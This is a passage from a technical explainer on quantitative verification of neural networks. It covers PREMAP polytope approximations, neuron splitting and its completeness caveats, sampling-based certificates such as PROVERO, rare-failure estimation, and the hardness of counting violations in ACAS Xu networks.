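Even much faster software lets input splitting handle only moderately wider input ranges. PREMAP2, the successor by Björklund and colleagues, is at least ten times faster on control tasks, which would cut the widest rejoin problem from ten minutes to about one. But if running time is proportional to the volume of the region, a tenfold speedup allows each of eight inputs to have a range only about 33% wider, because 1.33⁸ is about 10. With four inputs, the ranges could be 78% wider. A controller that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs, and a tenfold speedup would barely widen their ranges.

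Another option is to use a model designed to have simple preimages. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proposes a framework called TRIO, which builds models out of nonlinear transformations that depend on a radius. The simplest case would be a model whose output increases with the distance between the input and some centre c. The inputs with an output of at most t then form a ball around c, so we only need to find its radius r. We know the volume of a ball in any number of dimensions, so if the ball lies inside the input region, we can calculate the share without cutting up the region. It is also easy to optimise over the ball, since the maximum of a linear function a·x is a·c + r‖a‖. TRIO's models are more flexible than this but still have explicit preimages by design. However, someone has to train such a model to replace the existing controller, so the approach can't verify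 a network like the rejoin controller as it stands.

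## A digit classifier: splitting on neurons and the claim of completeness

An image classifier has far more inputs than any of the controllers. Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The network has six layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and ten outputs that score the digits 0 to 9. An output is allowed when the correct digit has the highest score, a condition expressed as nine inequalities.

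The experiments used two kinds of input region. In the first, every pixel can differ from its value in a given image by up to ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the second, the pixels in a small rectangular patch can take any value and the rest of the image stays fixed.

### Why halving pixels fails

Halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so the program would have to choose which pixels to split. But a single split hardly tightens the bounds. In the one-neuron example from the parking section, where h = x₁ + x₂ − 1, halving the range of x₁ narrowed the range of h by 25%. If h is instead a sum of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, halving one pixel's range narrows the range of h by 0.06%, so nearly every unstable neuron stays unstable.

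Choosing the cut also takes a lot of computation. PREMAP tries a cut along every input and computes two polytopes for each cut, which makes 1,568 polytopes per round, each with nine lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues report that this can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Neuron splitting divides a region in two along the boundary where h, the input to one unstable neuron, changes sign. The program replaces ReLU(h) with h on the piece where h ≥ 0 and with 0 on the piece where h ≤ 0. Both replacements are exact, so the neuron no longer contributes any error.

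In the one-neuron example, the inputs fill the unit square and

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A split on the only neuron cuts the square along its diagonal. Below the diagonal, g is 0.5 everywhere, so the polytope fills the whole triangle and has an area of 0.5. Above the diagonal, g is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is zero or more on a strip with an area of 0.375. The total is 0.875, the true share. Input splitting needed two cuts and three polytopes to reach the same total.

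With hundreds of neurons, the program needs a rule for choosing which one to split on. PREMAP runs the network on its sample points, counts how many fall on either side of h = 0 for each unstable neuron, and picks the neuron that divides them most evenly. If 10,000 points divide 5,100 to 4,900 at one neuron and 9,000 to 1,000 at another, it picks the first. Verifiers for the yes/no check usually pick the neuron that most improves the bound at the worst point of the region, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this may have little effect on the volume.

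An even division doesn't guarantee much improvement either. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 and is positive at half the points, while another's ranges from −1 to 3 and is positive at 80% of them. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU graph is at most 0.005 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second. The rule selects the first, even though splitting it removes almost no error unless the later weights magnify that error enormously.

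Björklund and colleagues tested ten such rules in random combinations and measured how fast the coverage improved. Combinations that included the even-division rule tended to progress more slowly, and those with rules based on the relaxation error progressed faster. PREMAP2 therefore uses a weighted mix of four error-based rules. The even-division rule had another purpose in the original program. By their account, that program draws one large set of points at the start and divides it at every split. After ten even splits, 10,000 points leave about ten per piece, and an uneven split could leave a piece with none. PREMAP2 avoids this by drawing new points when a piece has too few.

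### Carrying a split through the network

Splitting on a neuron allows it to be replaced by its exact formula on each side of the split. The condition h ≤ 0 also rules out many combinations of values elsewhere in the network. PREMAP uses this information through Lagrange multipliers, a technique it adapts from the verifier α,β-CROWN.

On the piece where h ≤ 0, βh is at most zero for any β ≥ 0, so the program can add it to a lower bound on g and still have a lower bound. On the piece where h ≥ 0, the program subtracts βh instead. It makes this change when backward propagation reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues back to the inputs.

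Adding a negative number to a lower bound looks like a step backwards, but it can cancel an approximation in an earlier layer. Let x range from −1 to 1, and suppose that the program has split on a second-layer neuron with the input

z = ReLU(x) − 0.5

Suppose also that on the piece where z ≤ 0, the network computes g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x). Every input on that piece is good, because ReLU(x) is at most 0.5. Without a multiplier, the program replaces ReLU(x) by its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and gets g(x) ≥ 0.1 − x/2. This certifies inputs only up to x = 0.2. With a multiplier, it starts from

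0.6 − ReLU(x) + β(ReLU(x) − 0.5)

With β = 1, the ReLU terms cancel, and the bound is 0.1 on the whole piece, which extends to x = 0.5. The best β isn't known in advance, so the program tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient descent, using the same smoothed estimate of volume.

The input h of a neuron in the first hidden layer is already linear in x, so there is no earlier approximation to cancel, and adding βh to the final bound only lowers the bound on the piece. Splitting on such a neuron can still help by narrowing the ranges of other neurons. The thorough way to find those ranges is to solve two linear programs per neuron after every split, which means a thousand or more programs each time for this classifier.

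PREMAP2 uses a method that takes less computation. Björklund and colleagues propagate the split condition back to earlier layers and the inputs, then recompute the later ranges with ordinary linear bounds. For example, if x₁ and x₂ range over the unit square and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, then neither can exceed 0.5, because neither can be negative. The piece therefore fits in a box with a quarter of the original area.

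### The completeness proof and its price

Input splitting may approach the preimage forever without reaching it. Neuron splitting has an end, because a network has finitely many neurons. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that their verification algorithm is complete, meaning that it always answers True or False and that its False answers are correct. The argument has four steps:

1. Each split fixes the sign of one unstable neuron on each of the two new pieces.
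2. After finitely many splits, no piece has an unstable neuron left. The network is linear on each piece, and every lower bound Lᵢ equals gᵢ.
3. The polytope on each piece therefore contains all the good inputs there, and together the polytopes equal the preimage.
4. Their total volume is now the volume of the preimage. If it is below p × vol(I), the property is false.

The drawback of splitting on neurons is that k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each sign pattern, which is about a billion for k = 30. The aircraft network VCAS has only three varying inputs, so geometry limits it to at most 1,562 pieces. That limit doesn't help with 784 inputs, because the boundaries of the 100 neurons in the first hidden layer alone can divide the input space into all 2¹⁰⁰ possible pieces, about 10³⁰. A small input region may contain far fewer.

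The algorithm also has an iteration limit, after which it returns Unknown. Under the papers' definition, a complete algorithm never returns Unknown, so the completeness proof applies only if the limit is high enough for the program to finish splitting. Each round adds one piece, and ten unstable neurons could require 1,024 pieces. With the limit of 1,000 rounds that Zhang and colleagues set for their controllers, the program is therefore sure to finish only if at most nine neurons are unstable.

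Even with unlimited rounds, the algorithm in the 2023 paper can wrongly return False, because it runs its exact check only when the sampled estimate reaches the target. In the one-neuron example with p = 0.87, the polytopes fill 0.875 of the square after one split, so the property is true. But with 10,000 random points from the whole square, the estimate falls below 0.87 about one time in fifteen.

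### When the boundary is not a plane

Step 3 of the proof also assumes that each piece is a polytope. This is true in the first hidden layer, because h is a linear function of the inputs, so h = 0 is a flat boundary. In a deeper layer, h depends on earlier ReLU neurons. If some of those are unstable, the boundary has bends, so the program can't add it to a polytope as a single inequality.

Zhang and colleagues instead build the constraint from linear bounds on h. They add that "any linear function between the linear upper and lower bounding functions" gives a valid splitting plane. The polytopes on either side of such a plane don't overlap, but they aren't guaranteed to contain only good inputs. ReLU(h) is never negative, so h is a valid upper bound on it only where h ≥ 0. If the plane puts some inputs with h < 0 on the "active" side, the program subtracts too little for a neuron with a negative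 coefficient, and its lower bound on g can be too high.

The neuron from the multiplier example shows this. Keep z = ReLU(x) − 0.5 with x between −1 and 1, but let the network's output be

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.3 − ReLU(z)

The good inputs are those with x ≥ 0.3, or 35% of the interval. Linear relaxation bounds z below by x − 0.5 and above by x/2. According to the remark, x/2 can serve as the splitting function, which puts the cut at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the program treats the neuron as active and replaces ReLU(z) with z. Everything cancels except the constant 0.2, so the program certifies every input from 0 to 1, or 50% of the interval, including the bad inputs between 0 and 0.3.

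To keep the polytopes sound, the program has to add a constraint that guarantees the sign it has assumed:

- On the active side, the lower bound on h must be zero or more.
- On the inactive side, the upper bound on h must be zero or less.

In the example, the active polytope then begins at x = 0.5 and the inactive side ends at x = 0. The program certifies 25% of the interval, all of which is good. The band between 0 and 0.5 belongs to neither side, because the bounds don't determine the sign of z there. A third polytope could cover this band. Ranges recomputed for the band alone would show that z is never positive there, and the program would then certify the inputs from 0.3 to 0.5, bringing the total to the true 35%.

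The multipliers also need the extra constraint, because βz is guaranteed to be zero or less only where z is zero or less. In the earlier multiplier example, the constraint limits the inactive polytope to x ≤ 0, which removes all the inputs between 0.2 and 0.5 that the multiplier had added.

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all neurons in earlier layers are already stable when the program splits a neuron. Splitting layer by layer would ensure this, but the even-division rule can pick an unstable neuron in any layer. They note that without the assumption, a split may reduce the certified volume. They add that the method is still complete, because h is linear on every piece once the program has split all the neurons. This is true only if the program then replaces its old constraints with exact ones. In the example, splitting the first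 neuron at x = 0 makes z equal to x − 0.5 for every x ≥ 0, so the inactive side should now extend to x = 0.5. If the program kept the old limit at 0, it would never certify the good inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 and could wrongly return False.

The pseudocode of PREMAP2 keeps the true sign condition as part of each set. The sets then contain only good inputs, but they are not always polytopes. Sampling can still estimate their volume, since running the network on a point shows the sign of every neuron. The exact volume methods no longer apply, because they need flat faces.

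### Results on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues set a target coverage of 0.75 and ran the program with and without multipliers. These are the results when every pixel can change by up to ε:

| ε | Without β: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) | With β: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.000 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.000 | 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 0.752 | 130.7 | 40 | 0.756 | 29.0 |
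| 0.08 | 522 | 0.751 | 305.9 | 290 | 0.751 | 218.5 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 0.165 | 507.1 | 563 | 0.751 | 365.6 |

The multipliers make the largest difference at 0.09, where they raise coverage from 0.165 to 0.751 with fewer polytopes and in less time. At 0.07, they reduce the number of polytopes by a factor of six.

The step from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the region by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². A proof that covers the whole region at 0.06 would therefore certify practically none of the region at 0.07. The number of polytopes grows far more slowly than the volume because it depends mainly on the unstable neurons, and the range of each neuron's input in the first hidden layer widens by only a sixth.

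Patches are harder:

| Patch | Without β: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) | With β: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 1 | 1.000 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.000 | 2.6 |
| 4 × 4, centre | 678 | 0.382 | 456.0 | 678 | 0.427 | 514.3 |
| 7 × 7, corner | 7 | 0.842 | 6.1 | 7 | 0.861 | 6.2 |
| 8 × 7, corner | 956 | 0.033 | 488.8 | 954 | 0.214 | 676.7 |

Adding seven pixels to the corner patch raises the number of polytopes from seven to more than 950, and coverage reaches only 0.214 even with multipliers. The multipliers add 38% to the computing time for this patch, although Zhang and colleagues describe the added time as marginal. They suggest that patches in the centre are harder because central pixels influence the output more and make more neurons unstable.

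The low coverage is probably due mostly to loose bounds, not to errors by the classifier. The program certifies at most about 43% of the region for a 4 × 4 patch, but the experiments with outer approximations suggest that the true share is higher. For a 10 × 10 patch in the centre, the whole region already met a target of 1.25 times the volume of the preimage, but the program had to refine the approximation to reach 1.1. The classifier is therefore right on roughly 80% to 91% of that region, and probably on a larger share for the much smaller 4 × 4 patch.

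Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, with patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels and a ten-minute time limit. In the non-trivial cases, it finished about three times as often as the original program.

### Sampled coverage in hundreds of dimensions

None of these coverages comes from an exact volume. Exact methods are infeasible when all 784 pixels vary. In a patch region, we can drop the fixed pixels, which leaves 9 inputs for the 3 × 3 patch and 16 for the 4 × 4. Computing an exact volume might be feasible for the 3 × 3 patch but would be difficult for the 4 × 4. The 8 × 7 patch, with 56 inputs, is too large for exact methods.

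Neuron splitting also adds sampling error that input splitting doesn't have, because there is no simple formula for the volume of a piece defined by the signs of several neurons. Björklund and colleagues estimate this volume by taking the share of sample points that fell on the piece's side of each split and multiplying these shares together. With 1,000 fresh points at each of ten even splits, the estimate for one piece would typically be off by about 10%. The error in the total is smaller, because overestimating the share on one side of a split means underestimating the share on the other side by the same amount.

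PREMAP2 measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling its points many times and recomputing the volumes. With 2,000 points, the 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. But the method fails when every sampled point lies inside the certified set, because every resample then also gives 100% and the interval has zero width, even if the set misses a small part of the region.

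This matters for Zhang and colleagues' comparison with α,β-CROWN. At ε = 0.026, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier is right on the whole region. At ε = 0.04, it returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP produced two polytopes in three seconds that cover 100% of the region "up to sampling error". The two tools were solving different problems, because α,β-CROWN has to rule out every counterexample, including any in a gap too small for PREMAP's sample to hit.

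We can check for such a gap without computing any volume. When there is a single polytope, as for the 3 × 3 patch, we find the lowest value of each of its nine linear formulas over the box, which takes one pass over the pixels. If none of these values is negative, the polytope fills the region, and the yes/no property is proved. For a region split on one first-layer neuron, the same check is a small linear program on each side of the split. Zhang and colleagues don't report this check for the two polytopes at ε = 0.04. If it succeeded, it would prove the property in a case that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

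## Image classifiers tested by sampling: a confidence statement instead of a proof

For the digit classifier, where each pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP used random samples to estimate how much of the input region its polytopes covered. If we have to sample to estimate the volume anyway, we may not need the polytopes. We could draw random images from the input region, run the classifier on each, and count how often it is right.

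This count tests the quantitative property directly, because a point drawn uniformly from the region gives an allowed output with a probability equal to the true share. Each run of the network is like tossing a coin that lands heads with that probability, so the number of runs needed is the same whether the network has two inputs, like the parking network, or 784. A larger network takes longer to run but doesn't need more runs. Sampling doesn't require the network's weights, so it works even on a network available only as an online service.

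### How many runs are enough

If the true share of good inputs is below 0.9, the probability of n successes in a row is below 0.9ⁿ, and 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00096. So if the classifier is right on 66 random images out of 66, we can claim the property with p = 0.9 at a confidence of 99.9%. For a required share p and an accepted chance of error δ, the number of runs without a failure has to be at least

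n = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/p)

| Required share p | Runs at confidence 99.9% | Runs at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 197 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 2,062 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 20.7 million |

Making the chance of error a million times smaller only triples the number of runs. Raising the required share p adds many more runs. When p is near 1, allowing a tenth as many bad inputs takes about ten times as many runs.

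The 66-run test is also strict. A classifier that is right on 99% of the region fails it almost half the time, because a single mistake is enough to fail. Hoeffding's inequality gives a test that tolerates mistakes. In n independent runs, the observed share exceeds the true share by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this gives n = 1,382. If the classifier is right on at least 95% of 1,382 random images, which allows 69 mistakes, we can again claim p = 0.9 at 99.9% confidence. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, would allow about 100.

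*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each trial is a whole episode in the simulator, so the result covers a long series of decisions and the motion between them, unlike a proof about single decisions. The episodes must be independent. *CORE-RL* also warns against the textbook error formula based on the normal distribution, which is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, that formula gives 100% plus or minus zero after 66 successes in 66 runs.

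These counts assume that the samples are used only to test the network. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) also uses its samples to fit a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the number of samples it needs depends on how flexible that function is. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers controllers with memory. It has to add the error of a separate classifier of the controller's histories to the sampling error.

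The 99.9% is the minimum probability that the test rejects a classifier that falls short of the requirement, not the probability that this classifier meets it. Suppose a company tests 1,000 classifiers, each of which is right on slightly less than 90% of its region. About one of them will pass the 66-run test and receive a false certificate. Retraining a bad classifier and testing it again until it passes has the same effect.

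### PROVERO and its margin

Baluta, Chua and colleagues turned this kind of test into a tool called PROVERO (*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Let v be the share of bad inputs, so p = 0.9 means v ≤ 0.1. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and a chance of error δ. PROVERO should return Yes if v ≤ θ and No if v > θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

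Its basic step distinguishes v ≤ θ₁ from v > θ₂ by comparing the observed share of bad inputs with a cut-off between the two. This takes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

runs. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, but the gap θ₂ − θ₁ does, and halving it roughly quadruples N. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first, on both sides of the threshold, and halves them only if it has no answer yet. Each step gets an equal part of δ, so that the chances of error add up to no more than δ. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating v precisely enough to decide would take more than 55 million runs. If v is actually 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 runs to return No.

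Baluta and colleagues tested 33 digit classifiers with 3,000 to 88,500 hidden neurons and five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million. PROVERO returned Yes or No within 600 seconds per image in more than 95% of the digit cases, and within 2,000 seconds in more than 98% of the ImageNet cases. It took about 30 seconds per image on the digit classifiers. On VGG16, one of the ImageNet networks, it needed about 658,000 runs per image at θ = η = 0.001, which takes 33 minutes at the reported 0.003 seconds per run. ERAN, a leading yes/no verifier at the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digits, it was inconclusive for more than half the inputs once pixels could change by more than 0.05.

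ERAN was attempting the stricter yes/no check. PROVERO's Yes is also weaker than the threshold θ suggests, because the guarantee limits wrong answers only when v is above θ + η. In one of the two settings for the digit classifiers, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a Yes rules out, with 99% confidence, only v > 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. Running the network 4,185 times without a mistake would support the same conclusion at the same confidence, while PROVERO used about 80,000 runs on average. With the extra runs, PROVERO rarely withholds a Yes from a network that meets the stricter threshold, whereas a network with v = 0.0001 would fail the simpler test about a third of the time.

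### A single test with three answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, removed this weakness and reduced the number of runs. After each run, their program computes lower and upper bounds on v that stay valid however often it checks them. It returns Yes as soon as the upper bound is at most θ, so a Yes now supports v ≤ θ itself. It returns No as soon as the lower bound is above θ + η, and gives no verdict if it reaches a limit first. In a paired comparison with the same θ, η and δ, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many runs.

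Li and colleagues wanted to test compilers, which rewrite a trained network to run faster on a particular chip. Rewriting changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, so the compiled network may classify some images differently from the original. In 840 checks, the testing program assessed whether the two versions classified at most 0.1% of the noisy copies of an input differently. It returned Yes in 817 checks, No in 4 and no verdict in 19.

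Sampling has an advantage over a polytope proof because it tests the software that people will use, while the proof covers only the function f that the weights define. One compiler fault replaced a smooth interpolation step with a cruder one, and the compiled network disagreed with the original on 6.5% of the noisy images. The sampling program returned No for all 30 test images, typically after about 1,000 runs. A proof about f would have missed the fault. But a sampling result applies only to the configuration tested. On one digit classifier, processing images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions.

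*ProCerDCL* also shows that a search made of repeated tests has a lower guaranteed confidence than a single test. Baluta and colleagues had used PROVERO to find the largest amount of noise at which it still returns Yes, and reported 99% confidence in the result. But each test in the search adds its own 1% chance of error, so with the 22 to 32 tests that Li and colleagues allow per search, the guaranteed confidence falls to between 68% and 78%. Dividing the allowed 1% chance of error, δ, among the tests restores 99% confidence but takes about 1.5 times as many runs of the network.

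### Random noise and deliberate attacks

In a region with hundreds of input dimensions, random sampling almost never hits the worst case. Suppose that each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε, and that a classifier fails only when the changes add up to more than 392ε. An attacker can make it fail by brightening every pixel by slightly more than half the allowed amount. With random noise, the positive and negative changes mostly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of failure below 10⁻⁴². Sampling would almost certainly miss these failures. A polytope proof for p = 0.9 wouldn't reveal them either, because the classifier does give allowed outputs on at least 90% of the region.

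Across their networks, Baluta and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.85 between the noise level at which PROVERO stops returning Yes and the smallest change needed for a deliberate attack to succeed. Li and colleagues used a different attack on 24 combinations of network and dataset and found an average of about 0.55. For the two residual networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.20. So a good result under random noise may give little information about how well a large classifier resists attacks.

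### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare, because it needs at least a few of them to estimate their share. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that approaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(x) that is zero or more exactly when x is a bad input. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The program then does the following:

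1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, except the last, which multiplies it by the share of points that are bad. Suppose the region is the unit square and the network fails only when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99. The share of bad inputs is then 0.00005, and 10,000 plain samples would miss them all about 61% of the time. Splitting would set its levels at x₁ + x₂ of about 1.55, 1.86, 1.955 and 1.986. About half of the points above the last level are bad, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.5 = 0.00005.

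The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of how rare failures are. A failure share of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 rounds, while plain sampling would need around 10²⁰ runs to see one failure. Webb and colleagues tried both methods on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They tested 500 properties, 172 of which have counterexamples. Plain sampling with ten billion runs per property missed the counterexamples for eight of them. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and typically took three seconds per property, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

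Each counterexample disproves the yes/no property, but the estimated share comes without a confidence level. The copies descend from a few survivors, so they aren't independent, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. If the program finds no failures, it stops once the estimate falls below a chosen limit and returns zero, which doesn't prove that there are none. It can miss failures if the score rises gradually towards a corner without failures and jumps above zero only in a small patch elsewhere, because step 3 may discard every point near the patch.

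Engineers who estimate how often structures fail use the same idea and call it subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes it as a chain of nested, more frequent events. Related methods can still miss failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three such regions, in which an existing adaptive sampler misses the third and produces a biased estimate.

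### When confidence can replace proof

Unlike a polytope proof, sampling can always give a wrong answer because of an unlucky sample, but we can make that chance very small. Raising the confidence for p = 0.9 to 1 − 10⁻⁹ takes 197 runs without a failure, which is less than a second for an ImageNet classifier at the speed above. Errors in verification software are much more common than one in a billion, as the rejected answers in the 2026 competition show. A sampling program can have bugs too, so 10⁻⁹ isn't the real chance that its certificate is wrong, but such a program is short and easy to check. If the requirement is a share of 90%, an engineer seems to gain little by replacing this confidence with a proof of the same share.

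Some recent methods combine the two approaches, and whether they produce a proof depends on how they use the samples. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network. The estimated bounds are tighter than those a verifier can prove and settle some competition problems that verifiers left open, but they hold only at a stated confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to locate the boundary between inputs with safe and unsafe outputs, then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

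A confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ is easy to confuse with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which takes far more samples to establish. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators should set an acceptable failure rate and let developers demonstrate it by sampling. They base this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are needed to show a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 200 million years at 0.003 seconds per run. If no run fails, 4.6 billion runs are enough to show the same thing, which would take 160 days.

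RoMA, the tool that Levy and Perl recommend, needs fewer runs because it assumes that the highest score given to a wrong class follows a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, and calculates the chance of failure from that curve. On small aircraft networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values. That is accurate enough to check a 90% requirement, but it is little evidence of accuracy at a rate of one in a billion, which lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normally distributed. For a network small enough to verify, proving that there are no bad inputs may be easier than demonstrating a failure rate that low.

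However high the confidence, sampling doesn't show which untested inputs are good. After 197 successes, we know that those 197 points are good and have a confidence statement about the overall share. A polytope proved good contains no bad inputs, so even an attacker can't find one there. A controller can also check in flight whether every state consistent with its measurements lies inside the polytope, and if the check fails, the aircraft can switch to a simpler backup controller. Levy and Perl also propose a monitor that triggers a fallback, but theirs detects when conditions leave the tested region and doesn't identify which states inside it are good.

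This advantage matters more for controllers than for image classifiers because the cart-pole's region covers states that the cart will pass through. The digit classifier's region contains only images that are within 0.09 of one stored image at all 784 pixels, and a new handwritten digit will almost never be that close.

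## ACAS Xu: why exact counting is hard and what probabilistic counting guarantees

A group at the University of Verona has developed several methods that lie between plain sampling and polytope proofs, and tested the first mainly on the ACAS Xu networks.

### The networks and property 2

ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft and advises turns, whereas VCAS advises climbs and descents. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2.7, for example, covers the second advisory and the seventh time. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50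 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict" and four turns. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Property 2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. A violation is any such encounter in which the network gives "clear of conflict" the highest score, which means it rates that option the worst of the five and tells the aircraft to turn.

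The violation rate is the share of the input region that gives disallowed outputs, so the quantitative property (I, O, p) holds when this rate is at most 1 − p.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) defined the task of counting the violating inputs. (DNN stands for deep neural network, and # is the usual symbol for counting.) To make the number of inputs finite, they round each input to a fixed number of decimals. In the one-neuron example from the parking section, x₁ and x₂ range over the unit square, and the bad inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. Rounding to two decimals gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 1,275 are bad. That is 12.5%, the same as the bad triangle's share of the square.

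### Why counting is harder than finding one violation

A problem belongs to the class NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a counterexample is in NP because we can check a proposed one by running the network once. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give us fast algorithms for all of them. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest of those.

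Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. A computer can quickly determine whether ten thousand workers can each get a different job they are qualified for, but Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the possible assignments is #P-complete.

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by turning any 3-SAT puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of parts:

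- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
- The output is the sum of all the clauses.

With n clauses, the output is n exactly when the input solves the puzzle. If we define an output of n as a violation, each solution corresponds to one violation. For the two clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or c", the output is 2 for six of the eight possible inputs, those where b or c is true. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle. The older proof that the yes/no check is NP-complete used the same construction but only had to preserve whether a solution exists, while the counting proof must also preserve the number of solutions.

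The one-to-one match depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If they could take any value in between, a = b = 0.5 would also satisfy the clause "a or b or c". For continuous regions, the hardness follows from the result on polytope volume in the VCAS section.

Both results still allow a good estimate by sampling. Counting violations exactly is hard, and so is estimating the count with a small relative error when violations are rare. An algorithm that was always correct to within a factor of two could distinguish no solutions from one, so it could solve 3-SAT. In a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, a single solution corresponds to a violation rate of about 10⁻³⁰, which sampling has almost no chance of detecting.

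### Exact counting by splitting the region

The exact algorithm by Marzari and colleagues uses a yes/no verifier to check whether a box contains any bad inputs and whether it contains any good ones. If there are no bad inputs, the box adds nothing to the count. If there are no good inputs, the whole box counts as bad. If there are both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half.

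In the one-neuron example, cuts at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 leave only the upper right quarter mixed. Cutting that quarter into four smaller squares gives one good square, one bad square (apart from one corner point) and two that the edge of the triangle crosses. Each further round doubles the number of mixed squares and halves their total area. After ten rounds, 1,024 mixed squares cover 0.02% of the input region. No finite set of boxes exactly fills a triangle, so the process never ends unless the program stops at a smallest size or counts on a grid. With five inputs, halving the undecided volume can take 16 times as many boxes along the boundary.

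PREMAP's polytopes needed only two cuts here because their faces can slant. Using boxes requires solving a separate verification problem at each step, which may take exponential time. On three small networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes. On every network with five or more inputs, including the ACAS Xu networks, it reached the 24-hour time limit.

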